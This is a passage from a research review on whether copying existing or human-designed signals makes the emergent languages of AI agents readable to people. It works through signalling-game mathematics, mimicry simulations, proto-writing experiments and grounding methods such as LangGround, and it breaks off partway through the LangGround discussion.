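# Whether copying existing or human-designed signals makes the language of AI agents readable to people

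## What it means for people to read a language that agents invented

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents develop, through training or simulated evolution, because it earns them reward. Researchers set the agents a task that needs cooperation, let one agent send symbols to another, and score the agents on the task. Nobody gives the symbols a meaning in advance. According to Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, the first messages mean nothing, and they take on meaning only as repeated trials push the agents towards success. The agents' code is the resulting mapping between signals and meanings.

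Agents often communicate very well in such codes, but an onlooker can understand almost nothing of them. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), two agents exchanged information about 64 objects that differed in colour, shape and line style. With a large vocabulary, the agents scored almost perfectly in training. In their code, the number pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both stood for a filled red triangle.

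Most research in the field has aimed at better performance. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) calls the interpretability of emergent languages a notable gap in the literature. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) says that most studies do not check whether the agents interpret a signal the same way, as long as they coordinate.

Letting agents reuse signals that already have a shared meaning might make their language readable to people. Here, a language is readable if a person can recover its meaning without having trained with the agents.

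### The Lewis signalling game

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described the standard model of a code that forms without prior agreement. A speaker sees which of several states the world is in. A listener cannot see the state but has to choose an action, and exactly one action fits each state. The speaker sends one signal from a fixed set, and the listener acts on it. Both earn a point if the action fits, so neither can gain by deceiving the other.

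Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, analyzes the smallest version of the signaling game, with two states, two signals and two actions. The speaker has four possible rules: two that give each state its own signal, and two that send the same signal whatever the state. The listener also has four, which makes sixteen pairings. In twelve of them the players succeed half the time, because at least one player ignores the state or the signal. In two pairings they always succeed. In the last two they always fail, even though each player's rule would work with a matching partner, because the speaker is using one code and the listener the other, so the listener would do better to ignore the signals.

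Lewis called the pairings that always succeed "signalling systems" and regarded them as conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that, on his analysis, a convention is a regularity that everyone prefers to follow if the others do, and that has an alternative people would have followed instead if the others did. Driving on the right is an example. A code in the signalling game is another, because the players would do equally well if the two signals were swapped throughout.

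### Why reward alone does not favour human meanings

The number of equally good codes grows quickly with the number of signals. A game with n signals has n! signalling systems, one for each way of matching signals to states (Hofbauer and Huttegger, 2008, *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*). With five states and five signals, that makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 perfect codes.

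Suppose the five states are water, food, fire, a snake and shelter, and the five signals are the English words for them. All 120 codes earn the agents the same reward, but only one gives every word its English meaning. In another, the agents send "fire" for water and "snake" for fire.

Hofbauer and Huttegger's payoff formula makes the gap between success and readability exact. Write P for the speaker's rule, with p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 if the speaker sends signal j in state i and 0 otherwise. Write Q for the listener's rule in the same way, with q<sub>ji</sub> = 1 if signal j leads to the action for state i. When all states count equally, the shared payoff is

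(1/n) Σ p<sub>ij</sub> q<sub>ji</sub>,

which is simply the share of states in which the listener ends up doing the right thing. It equals 1 for each of the 120 codes. Now replace the trained listener with a person who takes every word in its English sense, and put that person's fixed dictionary D in the place of Q. The same sum gives the share of messages the person understands. Call this the prior-meaning accuracy: the score of a reader who assumes that each signal still means what it meant before training.

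A person who reads the words as English gets all of them right in the English code, but on average only one in five in a perfect code picked at random. Each word keeps its English meaning in 24 of the 120 codes, so the expected number of matches is 5 × 24/120 = 1. A person who ignored the words and guessed would do as well. In 44 of the codes no word has its English meaning, so a pair of agents with a perfect score has a better than one in three chance of speaking a language in which a person would get every word wrong. One word matches in 45 of the codes, two in 20 and three in 10. Four matches are impossible, since the fifth word would then have to match as well.

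This calculation treats the 120 codes as equally likely, and ordinary training gives little reason to think otherwise. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely without showing the agent what to say. In a simple model of it, the speaker has an urn for each state, filled with balls labelled with signals, and the listener has an urn for each signal, filled with balls labelled with actions. Each draws a ball and sends the signal or takes the action on its label. After a success, both add another ball of the kind they drew. A signal that happens to work early on becomes more common, so it works more often. English plays no part in this, so if each urn starts with equal numbers of each kind of ball, any history of play is exactly as probable as the same history with the words swapped.

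The agents may also fall short of a perfect code. In the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett's simulations of urn learning, 9.6% of runs failed to reach one with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. The agents settle on one of the 120 codes only when learning goes well.

Huttegger, following Brian Skyrms, calls this problem the "curse of symmetry": every signalling system works equally well, so there is no reason to choose one over another. Modern neural networks have the same problem. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied self-play, in which agents train only with copies of themselves or with fixed partners. Relabelling the interchangeable parts of a game leaves the reward unchanged, so agents from separate training runs can settle on different labels and then fail badly when paired. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*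 (2022) gives the example of one agent that uses 0 for "cat" and another that uses 0 for "dog". A human reader is in much the same position as the second agent, having already learned a different code that works well.

Supervised learning favors human word meanings over others that would work equally well between agents. It trains an agent on examples of the wanted output, such as pictures paired with their human names. An agent that calls a cat "dog" then scores worse on those examples, even if its partner understands it perfectly.

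Reusing existing signals might also break the tie, by changing where the agents start. If the listener already goes to water on hearing "water", the speaker's best signal for water is "water" from the first round. In *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, Cope and McBurney (2024) proposed this kind of copying, or mimicry, as a way to get communication started. They measured the agents' rewards and how often the agents copied, but did not test whether a person could understand the resulting signals.

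Huttegger shows that every signalling system is a strict equilibrium, which means that a player who changes rules alone always does worse. Agents therefore have a reason to keep whatever code they begin with, including English. This result assumes that only one player changes and that the game's payoffs stay fixed. If both agents change together, or if the task starts to reward shorter messages or finer distinctions than English words make, they may abandon the human code. How arbitrary a convention is may also be a matter of degree. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, measures it by how likely the convention was to emerge. On that measure, starting agents with the human code makes it less arbitrary but does not change its payoff.

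### Form and meaning

Agents can reuse a signal's form, its sound or spelling, without reusing its meaning, or do the reverse. The example of the five states gives four cases, with "zop" as an invented signal.

| Signal | When the speaker sends it | What the agents reuse | What happens to a new reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "water" | Water is near | Form and meaning | Understands it |
| "water" | Fire is near | Form only | Misunderstands it, with no warning |
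| "zop" | Water is near | Meaning only | Draws a blank; one glossary entry would help |
| "zop" | Water is near, if it comes first in a message; a snake is near, if it comes second | Neither | Draws a blank; needs the rule as well as a glossary |

Kottur and colleagues produced codes much like the two "zop" rows. When they cut the vocabulary to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, the answering agent's second symbol could not be interpreted without the first. They then cut the answer symbols to four and removed that agent's memory between rounds. After this change, each question symbol stood for one attribute, and the answer 1 to a question about colour always meant blue. A person could not guess this code without being taught it, but could learn it from a short table.

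A familiar word with a changed meaning can do more harm than an unknown symbol. Someone who meets "zop" knows they don't understand it, and can ask, look it up or wait before acting. At worst they guess blindly among the five states and are right one time in five. Someone who reads "water" when the agents mean fire is wrong every time and has no reason to hesitate. This is the pairing in Huttegger's game that always fails, where each side has a good rule for a different code.

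Partial change is even harder to catch. Ten of the 120 codes keep the English meanings of three words and swap those of the other two. A reader of such a code understands 60% of messages, three times the rate of guessing, and a quick spot check might well find no errors. But the reader always misunderstands the two swapped words. If those are "snake" and "shelter", the mistake could be dangerous despite the 60% average.

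Some shifts in meaning do little harm, though. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained a speaker partly on human names for objects, then gave it pictures mostly of things those names didn't cover. It produced "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw the word picked the right picture out of two. It produced "fence" for a patch of land, and eight out of ten were right. People are good at connecting a word to something related. They also had only two pictures to choose from, and would presumably have chosen wrongly if the other one had shown an actual dolphin. So the harm depends on how far the meaning has moved and on what else the word could plausibly refer to.

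### Cues, designed codes and natural language

What a person can recover also depends on the kind of signal the agents reuse.

Some signals are cues in the environment. Smoke goes with fire, and in a simulation a sound may go with food. *Language, conventionality of* (Smith, 1998) distinguishes such natural connections from those that last only because people intend them to. Onomatopoeic words have a natural link to what they stand for, but most words do not. A person can read a cue only by knowing the regularity behind it. Most people know what smoke means, but they can't guess that a programmer has attached an arbitrary beep to food. And once agents can copy the beep, it no longer guarantees that food is there.

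Even a signal that looks self-explanatory may depend on prior understanding. Lewis's example of such a signal was a scarecrow placed chest-deep in quicksand to warn whoever comes next. Huttegger objects that the warning works only for someone who already takes the scarecrow to represent a person, and understands that the person could be them.

Codes that people design are a different case, because someone knows what the signals mean. The notes to a signalling model in NetLogo, a programming environment for simulating agents, mention the flags that ships use to warn each other of a mutiny or a cargo of explosives. The flags need not resemble what they stand for, as long as everyone involved agrees on their meanings. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes hand-designed protocols in general as interpretable, unlike learned ones. That is fair if the reader is an engineer with the specification,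 but someone who hasn't learned the code can't read the flags.

The figures that seem to favour designed codes need the same care. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) compares an emergent code with a protocol that people defined in advance. A classifier trained to identify an agent's situation from its symbols was right 58% of the time on the emergent code (chance was 25%) and 100% on the designed one. But the designed protocol assigned symbols to situations by a fixed rule, so a classifier with enough examples was almost certain to learn it. The result shows that the symbols carried the information, but not whether a person who had never seen the rule could have understood any of it. The designed protocol also had an efficiency penalty of about 50%, which would give agents a reason to abandon it if they could.

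*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) surveys 18 current protocols for agents built on language models and sorts their functions into three layers: making the connection, agreeing on syntax, and agreeing on meaning. Most of the protocols prioritize connection and syntax, so a person may be able to parse every field of a message and still be unsure what the agents take its contents to mean.

Natural language has by far the most readers, and they learned it without any contact with the agents. Hu and colleagues find that strangers who have to coordinate on bare symbols lack labels made meaningful by a prior shared context, and natural language supplies such labels. However, *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that agents lose efficiency and precision when they put plans and internal states into ordinary sentences, whereas emergent protocols serve the task and are not designed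 for human readability. If that is right, task reward may push agents to stop using the most readable kind of signal.

The simple model also fits natural language poorly. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) argues against treating meaning as a mapping from signals to things, because real languages tolerate ambiguity, refer to abstractions and depend on interaction over time. A dictionary test like the 120-code one suits single words with fixed referents, but is at best a first check for whole sentences.

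### Measures

Experiments report four measures in particular.

- **Task success** is the share of rounds in which the agents achieve their goal.
- **Purity** measures how well symbols line up with human categories. Researchers group objects by the symbol the speaker uses most for them, and count the share of objects that belong to the majority category of their group.
- **Topographic similarity** is the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among signals. It is high if similar things, such as a red triangle and a red square, get similar signals.
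- **The guess rate** is how often people pick the right meaning when they see a signal. Lazaridou and colleagues got 68% in their test with two pictures, where chance is 50%.

Agents can score high on task success and much lower on purity. Before Lazaridou and colleagues added any human names, their agents reached 100% task success with a purity of at most 46%, against about 19% by chance. Some pairs succeeded in 99% of rounds with only two symbols for 463 kinds of object, using one very roughly for living things and the other for non-living things. Two symbols can be enough when the listener only has to choose between two pictures. Swapping two words throughout a code can leave reward, purity and topographic similarity unchanged, but it does change the guess rate and prior-meaning accuracy.

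### Readable compared with what, to whom, and for how long

Judging whether reused signals make a code readable requires a baseline. The obvious one is the code that the same agents develop on the same task when they have nothing to copy. Chance is another, and the two can give different impressions. In the five-state game, a rise in prior-meaning accuracy from 20% to 40% would double the score but still leave most messages misread.

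How readable a language is also depends on who reads it. A classifier trained on thousands of the agents' messages and an engineer with a specification start with different information about the symbols, and a member of the public starts with none. Readers can also recover different things from a signal. Zubek and colleagues report Skyrms's distinction between the information a signal carries about the state the speaker saw and the information it carries about the action the listener will take. Either one can be inferred from the other in a perfect code, but if the code is imperfect, a person might predict the listener's next move and be quite wrong about what the speaker saw.

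The timing of a readability test also matters. A code that starts from human words is readable at first by construction, so testing it then proves little. The useful comparison is between agents that reuse meaningful signals and agents that do not, after both have trained under reward for long enough to change their codes. The messages are then read by a person who has seen neither group's messages before.

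## Simulations in which agents copy signals they find around them

Two agents without a working code have trouble developing one, because the speaker gains nothing by signalling until the listener responds usefully, and the listener gains nothing by responding until the signals carry information. Dylan Cope calls this the "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Dylan Cope presents paper at ALIFE 2024* (2024), a news item from STAI CDT, Cope's doctoral programme.

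This deadlock can prevent communication from ever developing. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) put simulated agents on a grid with scattered food and gave each agent a light. The agents would have eaten more if they had switched on their lights at food and walked towards other agents' lights, but they started out doing neither. Communication did not develop in any of 500 runs of 1,000 generations each. It developed only when the researchers started the population with one of the two habits.

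Cope and McBurney propose that the environment can give a listener the habit of responding to a signal. If food makes a noise, a listener that walks towards the noise will eat more, even if no other agent signals. A speaker that finds food can then bring the listener over by making the same noise.

### How an outside signal breaks the deadlock

The argument is easiest to follow with the five states from the earlier example: water, food, fire, a snake and shelter. Write z for the state the speaker sees, m for the signal and a for the listener's action. The payoff U is 1 if the action fits the state and 0 if it doesn't. After hearing m, the listener can expect action a to earn

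Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z|m) U(a|z),

which in this game is just the probability that a is the right action. An untrained speaker signals at random, so that probability is 0.2 for every action, whatever the listener hears. The listener might as well guess. And as long as the listener guesses, every signal the speaker could send leads to the right action one time in five, so the speaker has no reason to prefer one signal to another.

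Now suppose that a share P(S) of the signals come from an external source, and that the listener can't tell which ones. The listener's belief becomes

P(z|m) = P(S) × P(z|m, S) + (1 − P(S)) × P(z).

If the source is fully reliable and P(S) = 0.2, a listener that hears "water" should give water a probability of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and each of the other four states 0.16. This is weak evidence, and a listener that heads for water will still be wrong 64% of the time. But heading for water now has the highest expected reward, so a listener that maximises its reward will do it every time. A speaker near water can then get the right action with certainty by sending "water".

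The formula assumes that the source and the untrained speaker use each signal equally often. If the source sent only "water", that word would become more informative (the probability would rise to about 0.64), but the listener would learn nothing from it about the other four.

Cope and McBurney do not discuss what this means for readability, but it can be inferred from their results. A reliable source with a signal for every state gives agents a reason to choose one of the 120 perfect codes over the rest, because the listener learns the source's code first and the speaker does best by adopting it. A person who knew that code would understand 36% of the signals while the speaker was still signalling at random, and all of them once the speaker had learned to copy. In theory, then, the agents should favour a readable code, at least at the outset and for people who know the source's code.

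A larger P(S) isn't always better. If the source sends most of the signals, the speaker's own signals rarely matter, and the speaker gets only a noisy estimate of their value. Cope and McBurney suggest that a source might help most if it later faded or disappeared, but they leave this case for future work.

### When signalling has a cost

Agents usually have something else to do with their time. Cope and McBurney add this to the model by letting the speaker earn a fixed reward u for the team whenever it does not signal. The listener still earns 1 for a correct guess. A team that never communicates can therefore expect

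α = u + 1/|Z|,

where |Z| is the number of states. With u = 0.3 and five states, α is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Perfect communication earns 1, so it is the best strategy overall whenever α is below 1.

The difficulty lies in getting there by small steps. Imagine an optimiser that compares the silent team with a variant whose speaker signals in a share q of the rounds, and whose listener is right in a share g of those. The variant earns

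α(1 − q) + gq,

which is more than α only if g is greater than α. This is Cope and McBurney's Theorem 1. The frequency of signalling drops out, so a team cannot get round the threshold by signalling only rarely. In the example, the listener has to be right more than 50% of the time, when guessing gives 20%. A team that has already doubled its accuracy to 40%, and signals in one round out of ten, earns 0.49 and loses to the silent team's 0.50. Selection removes the half-formed code even though the finished one would double the payoff.

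Theorem 2 covers the opposite starting point, in which the speaker always signals and the listener always guesses. That team scores only 0.2, and any improvement in the listener's accuracy raises its score. The trap exists only for teams that have learned to do well without signaling.

External signals help with the trap because they train the listener in advance. Cope and McBurney compare a listener that responds at random with a "competent" one, which answers each signal with a different action. Let p be the chance of a mutation that shifts a large part of an agent's behaviour to some new action, and let |A<sup>s</sup>| and |A<sup>l</sup>| be the number of actions open to the speaker and the listener. With a competent listener, only the speaker has to switch to the right signal, which has probability p/|A<sup>s</sup>|. With a random listener, both agents have to change at once and in matching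 ways, which has a probability below p²/(|A<sup>s</sup>||A<sup>l</sup>|).

For example, suppose p is 1%, the speaker has six actions (five signals and one other) and the listener has five. The chance of a useful mutation is then 1 in 600 with the competent listener and less than 1 in 300,000 with the random one.

The comparison assumes that mutations in the two agents are independent, that the whole population shares the same listener, and that each external signal identifies one state with certainty. The source also has to cover every state, or the listener will not become competent for all of them. In one respect the comparison probably understates the benefit, because it requires a large mutation in both cases. A competent listener is right every time it hears the right signal, so its success rate is above any threshold below 1. By Theorem 1, even a slight shift towards that signal should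 then be beneficial. Cope and McBurney work out the argument for evolution and say that a similar one could be made for reinforcement learning.

### The gridworld experiments

Cope and McBurney tested the idea in a simple simulated world. Two agents move around a square grid and collect a resource by standing on its tile at the same time, after which a new resource appears somewhere else. Over 50 time steps, the agents earn 10 points for each collection and lose 0.1 for each step without one. An agent can see whether it is on a resource. It can also hear signals within a limited range and tell roughly which direction they come from, but not who or what sent them. Resources emit signals at random intervals. Agents can also emit signals, but must stand still for the step in which they do so.

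The experiments differ in whether the agents can make the same sounds as the resources. When they can, an agent that has found a resource can call its partner over by making that resource's sound.

The first simulations used evolution, on a 5 × 5 grid with populations of 256. The agents had five signals and the resources had one. Seven of the ten runs with copying failed to converge, as did seven of the ten without it. Cope and McBurney plotted only the remaining six and report a significant effect from the ability to copy, but three runs per condition are weak evidence. The theory's main prediction is that copying makes communication more likely to start at all. The equal number of failures doesn't support that prediction, though ten runs per condition are too few to rule out a real difference.

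The reinforcement learning experiments are stronger. Cope and McBurney used a 10 × 10 grid, gave the resources five signals and ran ten seeds (training runs with different random starting points) in each of three conditions. All 30 runs succeeded. The table gives the rewards after five million steps. Its last column converts them into resources per episode, assuming that each reward is the total for 50 steps.

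| Signals shared by agents and resources | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Resources collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (full overlap) | 8.51 | 0.91 | about 1.3 |
| One (partial overlap) | 11.90 | 1.26 | about 1.7 |
| None | 9.84 | 7.92 | about 1.5 |

The clearest effect of copying is that it made results much more consistent across teams, some of which did very well and others badly without it. If the standard deviations describe the spread between seeds, the average lead of partial overlap over no overlap is 2.06 points with a standard error of about 2.5, which chance could easily produce. On the same assumption, the gap of 3.39 points between partial and full overlap has a standard error of about 0.5 and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

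Teams did better when they could copy some signals than when they could copy all of them. Teams with full overlap were among the first to improve, but they levelled off at a lower reward, and the best teams with no overlap ended well above them.

Cope and McBurney also tracked how often agents in the partial condition used the one signal they shared with the resources. Its use rose sharply at about the same time as performance, then began to fall once performance levelled off. The agents apparently relied on the shared signal to start communicating, then shifted partly to signals of their own.

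### Copy or original

Cope and McBurney's explanation is that a listener cannot tell a copied signal from the original. If the partner made the sound while standing on a resource, the listener earns the reward as soon as it gets there. If a resource made the sound, there may be nobody on the tile, and the listener would have to wait there for a partner. With full overlap, agents can only make sounds that resources also make. With partial overlap, they also have signals that only agents make, which they can use once they know how to respond to each other.

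A person listening in would have the same problem. If a quarter of the beeps come from food and the rest from agents, who make half of theirs at food, someone who infers food from every beep is right 62.5% of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5). The listener cannot tell from the sound which beeps those are.

Unlike the listening agent, people can often consult a log that records the sender of every signal, which would let them tell copies from originals. But they could not learn from the log what an agent meant by its beep.

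No person read the signals of Cope and McBurney's agents, and the study's measure of copying cannot replace a test of readability because it counts how often an agent sends a signal that resources also use, whatever the circumstances. An agent that made the resource's sound only when lost would score as high as one that made it only at a resource. In the terms of the earlier table, the experiment recorded reuse of form but did not show whether the agents also reused meaning.

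In *PhD Research*, a page outlining Cope's doctoral project, Cope treats decoding emergent languages as a separate problem. Cope's solution is to build a new agent that learns a community's language from a record of its messages and actions so that it can join in.

### From a signal that works to one people can read

Even if copying reliably helps communication start, more has to be true before people can read the result.

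People can read copied signals only if they already know the source's code, and the resources' signals in the gridworld are arbitrary. Copying can preserve a signal's readability but can't add to it. The argument that mimicry can lead to readable language therefore applies only to copying human signals, which these agents never encountered.

The source must also have signals for the things agents want to say. In the evolution experiments, the source had one signal and the agents had five, so four of the agents' signals had no prior meaning to preserve. Agents may also have little use for repeating information they can already get from the source. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication in evolved e-puck robots*, evolved pairs of simulated robots that had to find a feeding area and could send each other a one-bit signal. When the robots also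 had a compass pointing to the food, they stopped using the signal. This was a single run, but the reasoning applies generally, because a signal is useful only if it tells listeners something they can't find out otherwise. In Cope and McBurney's world, a copied signal can still help, because a resource is silent some of the time and out of earshot most of the time. But a listener often can't learn from the resource where its partner is, so agents have a reason to make the copied sound mean "I am here", which is close to its original meaning but not the same.

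For people to read a copied signal correctly, the agents must also copy its meaning, not just its form. High reward doesn't guarantee this. In Montes-Gonzalez's three runs in a small arena without the compass, the pairs of robots performed about equally well with different strategies. One pair signalled about food, another kept the signal on permanently as a beacon, and the third didn't use it. Someone who took the signal to mean "food here" would have understood the first pair but been misled by the second. Agents built on language models can be misread in a similar way. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), they often sent each other payoff figures from the game they were playing, but variations in these messages had no decodable link to what the agents did.

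Finally, the borrowed meaning has to survive further training. The decline in copying in the gridworld suggests that it may not, but Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, found that a code that grew out of an existing cue kept its meaning.

Bernard and colleagues simulated a sender and a receiver that could communicate only in a shared nest. Food was at one of five sites on a circle, and only the sender could detect it. The researchers gave the sender a signal of variable strength and expected the strength to indicate the food's location. Instead, the receivers used timing. A sender that had found food close to the nest came back sooner, so the moment the signal began indicated the location. Receivers started to benefit from this within a generation or two of the first differences in arrival time.

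When the researchers made senders move at a fixed speed, which removed the timing cue, a code based on signal strength did evolve. It took 42 times as long to appear, but receivers eventually scored higher with it, at 0.510 compared with 0.472 for the timing code and 0.2 without communication. Even so, none of the 40 populations that could use timing switched to signal strength in 25,000 generations. Bernard and colleagues think that switching would have required a period in which neither code worked well.

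They add that a new code can develop alongside an old one if it doesn't interfere with it. This may explain the difference from the gridworld, where agents with partial overlap had spare signals and could start using them without giving up the borrowed code. The training methods also differed, and either factor could be responsible. If spare signals are the reason, agents with a larger vocabulary should leave a borrowed code more easily.

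Blythe and Scott-Phillips found that a borrowed response can also fail even when no better code is available. In some of their populations, agents began with a habit of walking towards lights, the kind of existing response that copying relies on. Communication developed less strongly in these populations if mutations could make the lights unreliable. Random drift was enough to cause this, since no agent gained from unreliable lights. In Cope and McBurney's world, the resources keep signalling, which gives listeners a continuing reason to respond and may protect the habit.

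Even a simple code with a natural basis can be hard for people to read. The agents in Bernard and colleagues' study used a timing code, but the researchers, who had built the system, looked for the meaning in signal strength. They found the code only by interfering with the signals, and someone who simply watched the agents would probably have missed it. Delaying or advancing the start of the signal reduced performance in 38 of the 40 populations, and fixing its duration reduced performance in 21.

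### Why deception preserves a copy and cooperation may not

Most mimicry in nature is deceptive. A harmless insect that looks like a wasp benefits because birds have learned to leave wasps alone. Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *From Cues to Signals*, reproduced this with digital predators and prey. Some of the prey could evolve to change their appearance, and they came to favour the look of poisonous prey only where the poison was strong enough for predators to have learned to avoid those prey. In Cope and McBurney's model, a reliable source also trains a response that copies then exploit, but the speaker and listener have the same goal.

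This affects how accurate a copy has to be. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* explains that a copy need only be good enough to fool its receiver, but a receiver harmed by the deception does best to detect every fake. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, birds learned over about ten days to tell artificial wasps from imitations, and the more wasp-like imitations were better protected. A cooperative listener loses nothing by accepting a crude copy, so it gives the speaker no reason to copy more accurately.

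Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025), in *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, compared the two situations directly. Five agents first learned to respond to images of handwritten digits, with a different correct action for each digit. They then also began to receive images from one another. The sender knew the correct action and made a drawing from two curves, and the simulation added some noise to it. Receivers processed drawings and real digits with the same neural network and could not tell which they were looking at. The digits played the same role as the resource sounds in the gridworld.

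In the deceptive condition, senders earned a reward for tricking receivers into acting, and receivers got a penalty when the trick worked. Receivers became more selective and senders drew more convincing digits, until the drawings were close replicas of real digits.

The drawings of cooperating agents, by contrast, lost their resemblance to digits. When agents cooperated from the start, their drawings looked vaguely like digits at first and soon became abstract symbols. Other agents went through 300 epochs (passes of training) of deception before they began to cooperate. Their drawings were good replicas when cooperation began, but later lost the resemblance. In both cases the agents continued to understand each other. Drawings become simpler in a similar way when people play drawing games repeatedly with the same partners.

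Spiegel and colleagues measured the change with what they call an iconicity probe, a separate classifier trained on the real digits. The classifier assigns each drawing a probability for every digit, and the researchers computed the entropy of those probabilities. Entropy is low when one digit gets most of the probability and high when the probability is spread across several digits. Over ten runs, entropy fell soon after communication began and later rose steeply as the agents cooperated.

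The probe's score is only loosely related to whether people could read the drawings. Entropy reflects how confident the classifier is, regardless of whether it is right. If agents used a perfectly drawn 3 to call for the action that goes with 7, the probe would rate the drawing as highly iconic, but a person would misread it. The probe could also underrate readability, since people recognise many rough sketches that a classifier trained on handwriting might not. It does show that the drawings stopped looking like digits. *A Grounded and Naturalistic Approach to Language Invention* (2025), Spiegel's summary of the work, describes the final signs as unrecognizable symbols, but that is the researcher's judgement rather than the result of a test with readers.

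The experiment also doesn't show that cooperation alone caused the drift. In the cooperative runs, Spiegel and colleagues also made communication more rewarding than dealing with the environment directly, and the share of real digits among the images fell as training went on. A sender gains less by imitating real digits when the receiver sees fewer of them. Penalties for large or curved drawings changed the signs further. The falling share of real digits and the drawing penalties may therefore account for much of the drift.

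The deceptive replicas aren't a model for readable language either, because the sender copies the form exactly but uses it to convey something false. A person shown a perfect 3 would know which action the sender wanted from the receiver, but would be wrong to conclude that the true state was 3. The deceptive condition does suggest that for form to last, receivers must have something to lose by accepting a poor copy.

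A second set of simulations used photographs of ten kinds of things, such as palm trees and spiders. A drawing made of three curves cannot look much like a photograph of a palm tree, so agents that responded to drawings exactly as they would to photographs learned to communicate very slowly, and did so with abstract symbols. Spiegel and colleagues gave other agents what they call visual theory of mind, the ability to reason about what a partner can draw and how it sees. The sender favours drawings whose resemblance to the intended thing is strong compared with their total resemblance to all the other things. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to infer from the drawing what the sender probably meant, allowing for how hard each thing is to draw. For example, early scribbles looked more like spiders than palm trees to the agents, so a receiver should be slow to conclude that a scribble is a spider.

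These agents could communicate about half of the ten things almost immediately, using signs that resembled what they stood for, but the signs grew abstract over time. This happened even though half of the images that receivers saw still came from the environment. Unlike those in the digit experiments, these receivers could tell a drawing from a real image, so a sender no longer had to match the original to get the right response. Cope and McBurney's agents did worse because they lacked this ability. If each result also holds in the other's setting, making copies distinguishable from originals would help agents coordinate but remove one of the few pressures that keep a borrowed signal close to the meaning people know.

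## Experiments that teach agents human words while they learn to communicate

Reward gave the copying agents no lasting incentive to keep a borrowed signal close to its original meaning. In a second group of experiments, agents still earn reward for cooperating, but they also train on examples of how a person, or a stand-in for a person, would describe what the agents see. This training penalizes them for changing a word's meaning.

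### Naming pictures between rounds of a game

Lazaridou and colleagues ran the first direct test of this idea in 2016, when the agents in such studies were small networks that sent one symbol at a time. The speaker saw two photographs and sent one of 100 symbols, and the listener had to identify the target photograph from that symbol. In the version with human words, the speaker spent about half its training steps on this game and the other half naming objects in pictures, choosing from 100 ordinary names. The two tasks shared part of the network, so the names could carry over into the game, but the speaker got no extra reward for using them there.

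The naming task raised purity from 41% to 70%. Part of that rise came from the speaker using more symbols, 88 instead of 38, because dividing the same objects among more symbols makes the groups purer even by chance. Chance alone would have given 18% purity without the task and 33% with it, so the margin over chance grew from 23 to 37 percentage points.

In 632 of the test pairs, the speaker had learned a name for the target. It sent exactly that name in 47% of them, compared with 1% for a random symbol. A reader who accepted only the correct name would have rejected more than half of these messages. The agents still reached full coordination, since an imprecise name can be enough to tell two photographs apart.

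The speaker called the stretch of sea "dolphin" in a harder follow-up experiment, where it still learned its names from one collection of photographs but played the game with another. People had described the new photographs in their own words, and those descriptions included one of the 100 names in only 25 of the 298 pairs tested. People picked the target 68% of the time. If they either understood a word or guessed, they understood 36% of the words and guessed correctly on half of the rest.

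Lazaridou and colleagues did not compare the 68% with a score for agents that had never learned names. Such agents have no words to show people, which makes the comparison awkward but not impossible. One could label their symbols with random words, and people would presumably score about 50%. A more informative test would give each symbol the English word that best fitted how the agents used it. If people did as well with those labels, the naming task would have helped them only by attaching words to the symbols, not by making the agents' categories more human. The rise in purity suggests that the categories did change, because purity depends on how symbols group objects, whatever the symbols are called. But nobody knows how much of the 68% came from better categories and how much from having labels at all.

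### Pulling messages towards English sentences

Researchers also use the word "grounding" for training that involves no human words. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) trained each agent to compress what it saw into a short message from which it could reconstruct the original view, which guarantees that messages carry information about the world. In a game where two agents had to tell each other which of ten kinds of picture they saw, these agents did better than agents that learned to communicate from reward alone, which did little better than guessing. The messages are still a private code to human readers, and Lin and colleagues note that their agents "need not use the same symbols to mean the same things".

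LangGround, a method from 2024, ties messages to English instead. It works in four steps.

1. Agents built on the language model GPT-4 play the same game through a text interface and talk to each other in English. The developers record what each agent saw, what it did and what it wrote, which gives roughly 1,900 to 2,600 examples per task.
2. A separate model turns each English message into an embedding, here a list of 256 numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
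3. New agents learn the game by reinforcement learning and send each other lists of 256 numbers. Whenever one of them is in a recorded situation, it pays a penalty of 1 − cos(c, e), where c is its message and e is the embedding of GPT-4's message. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A weight λ sets how much this penalty counts against the reward.
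4. To read a message, a person looks up the recorded sentence whose embedding lies closest to it.

The last step always gives the reader fluent English, whatever the agents have sent. The developers tested this in a hunting game by keeping the prey away from four positions during training and then putting it there. When the prey was at (1,1), the lookup returned a sentence about moving up to a prey at (1,0). The similarity score for that position was 0.81, almost the same as for the three positions where the example sentence gave the right coordinates. A person who trusted the sentence would have gone to the wrong square with no hint of a problem.

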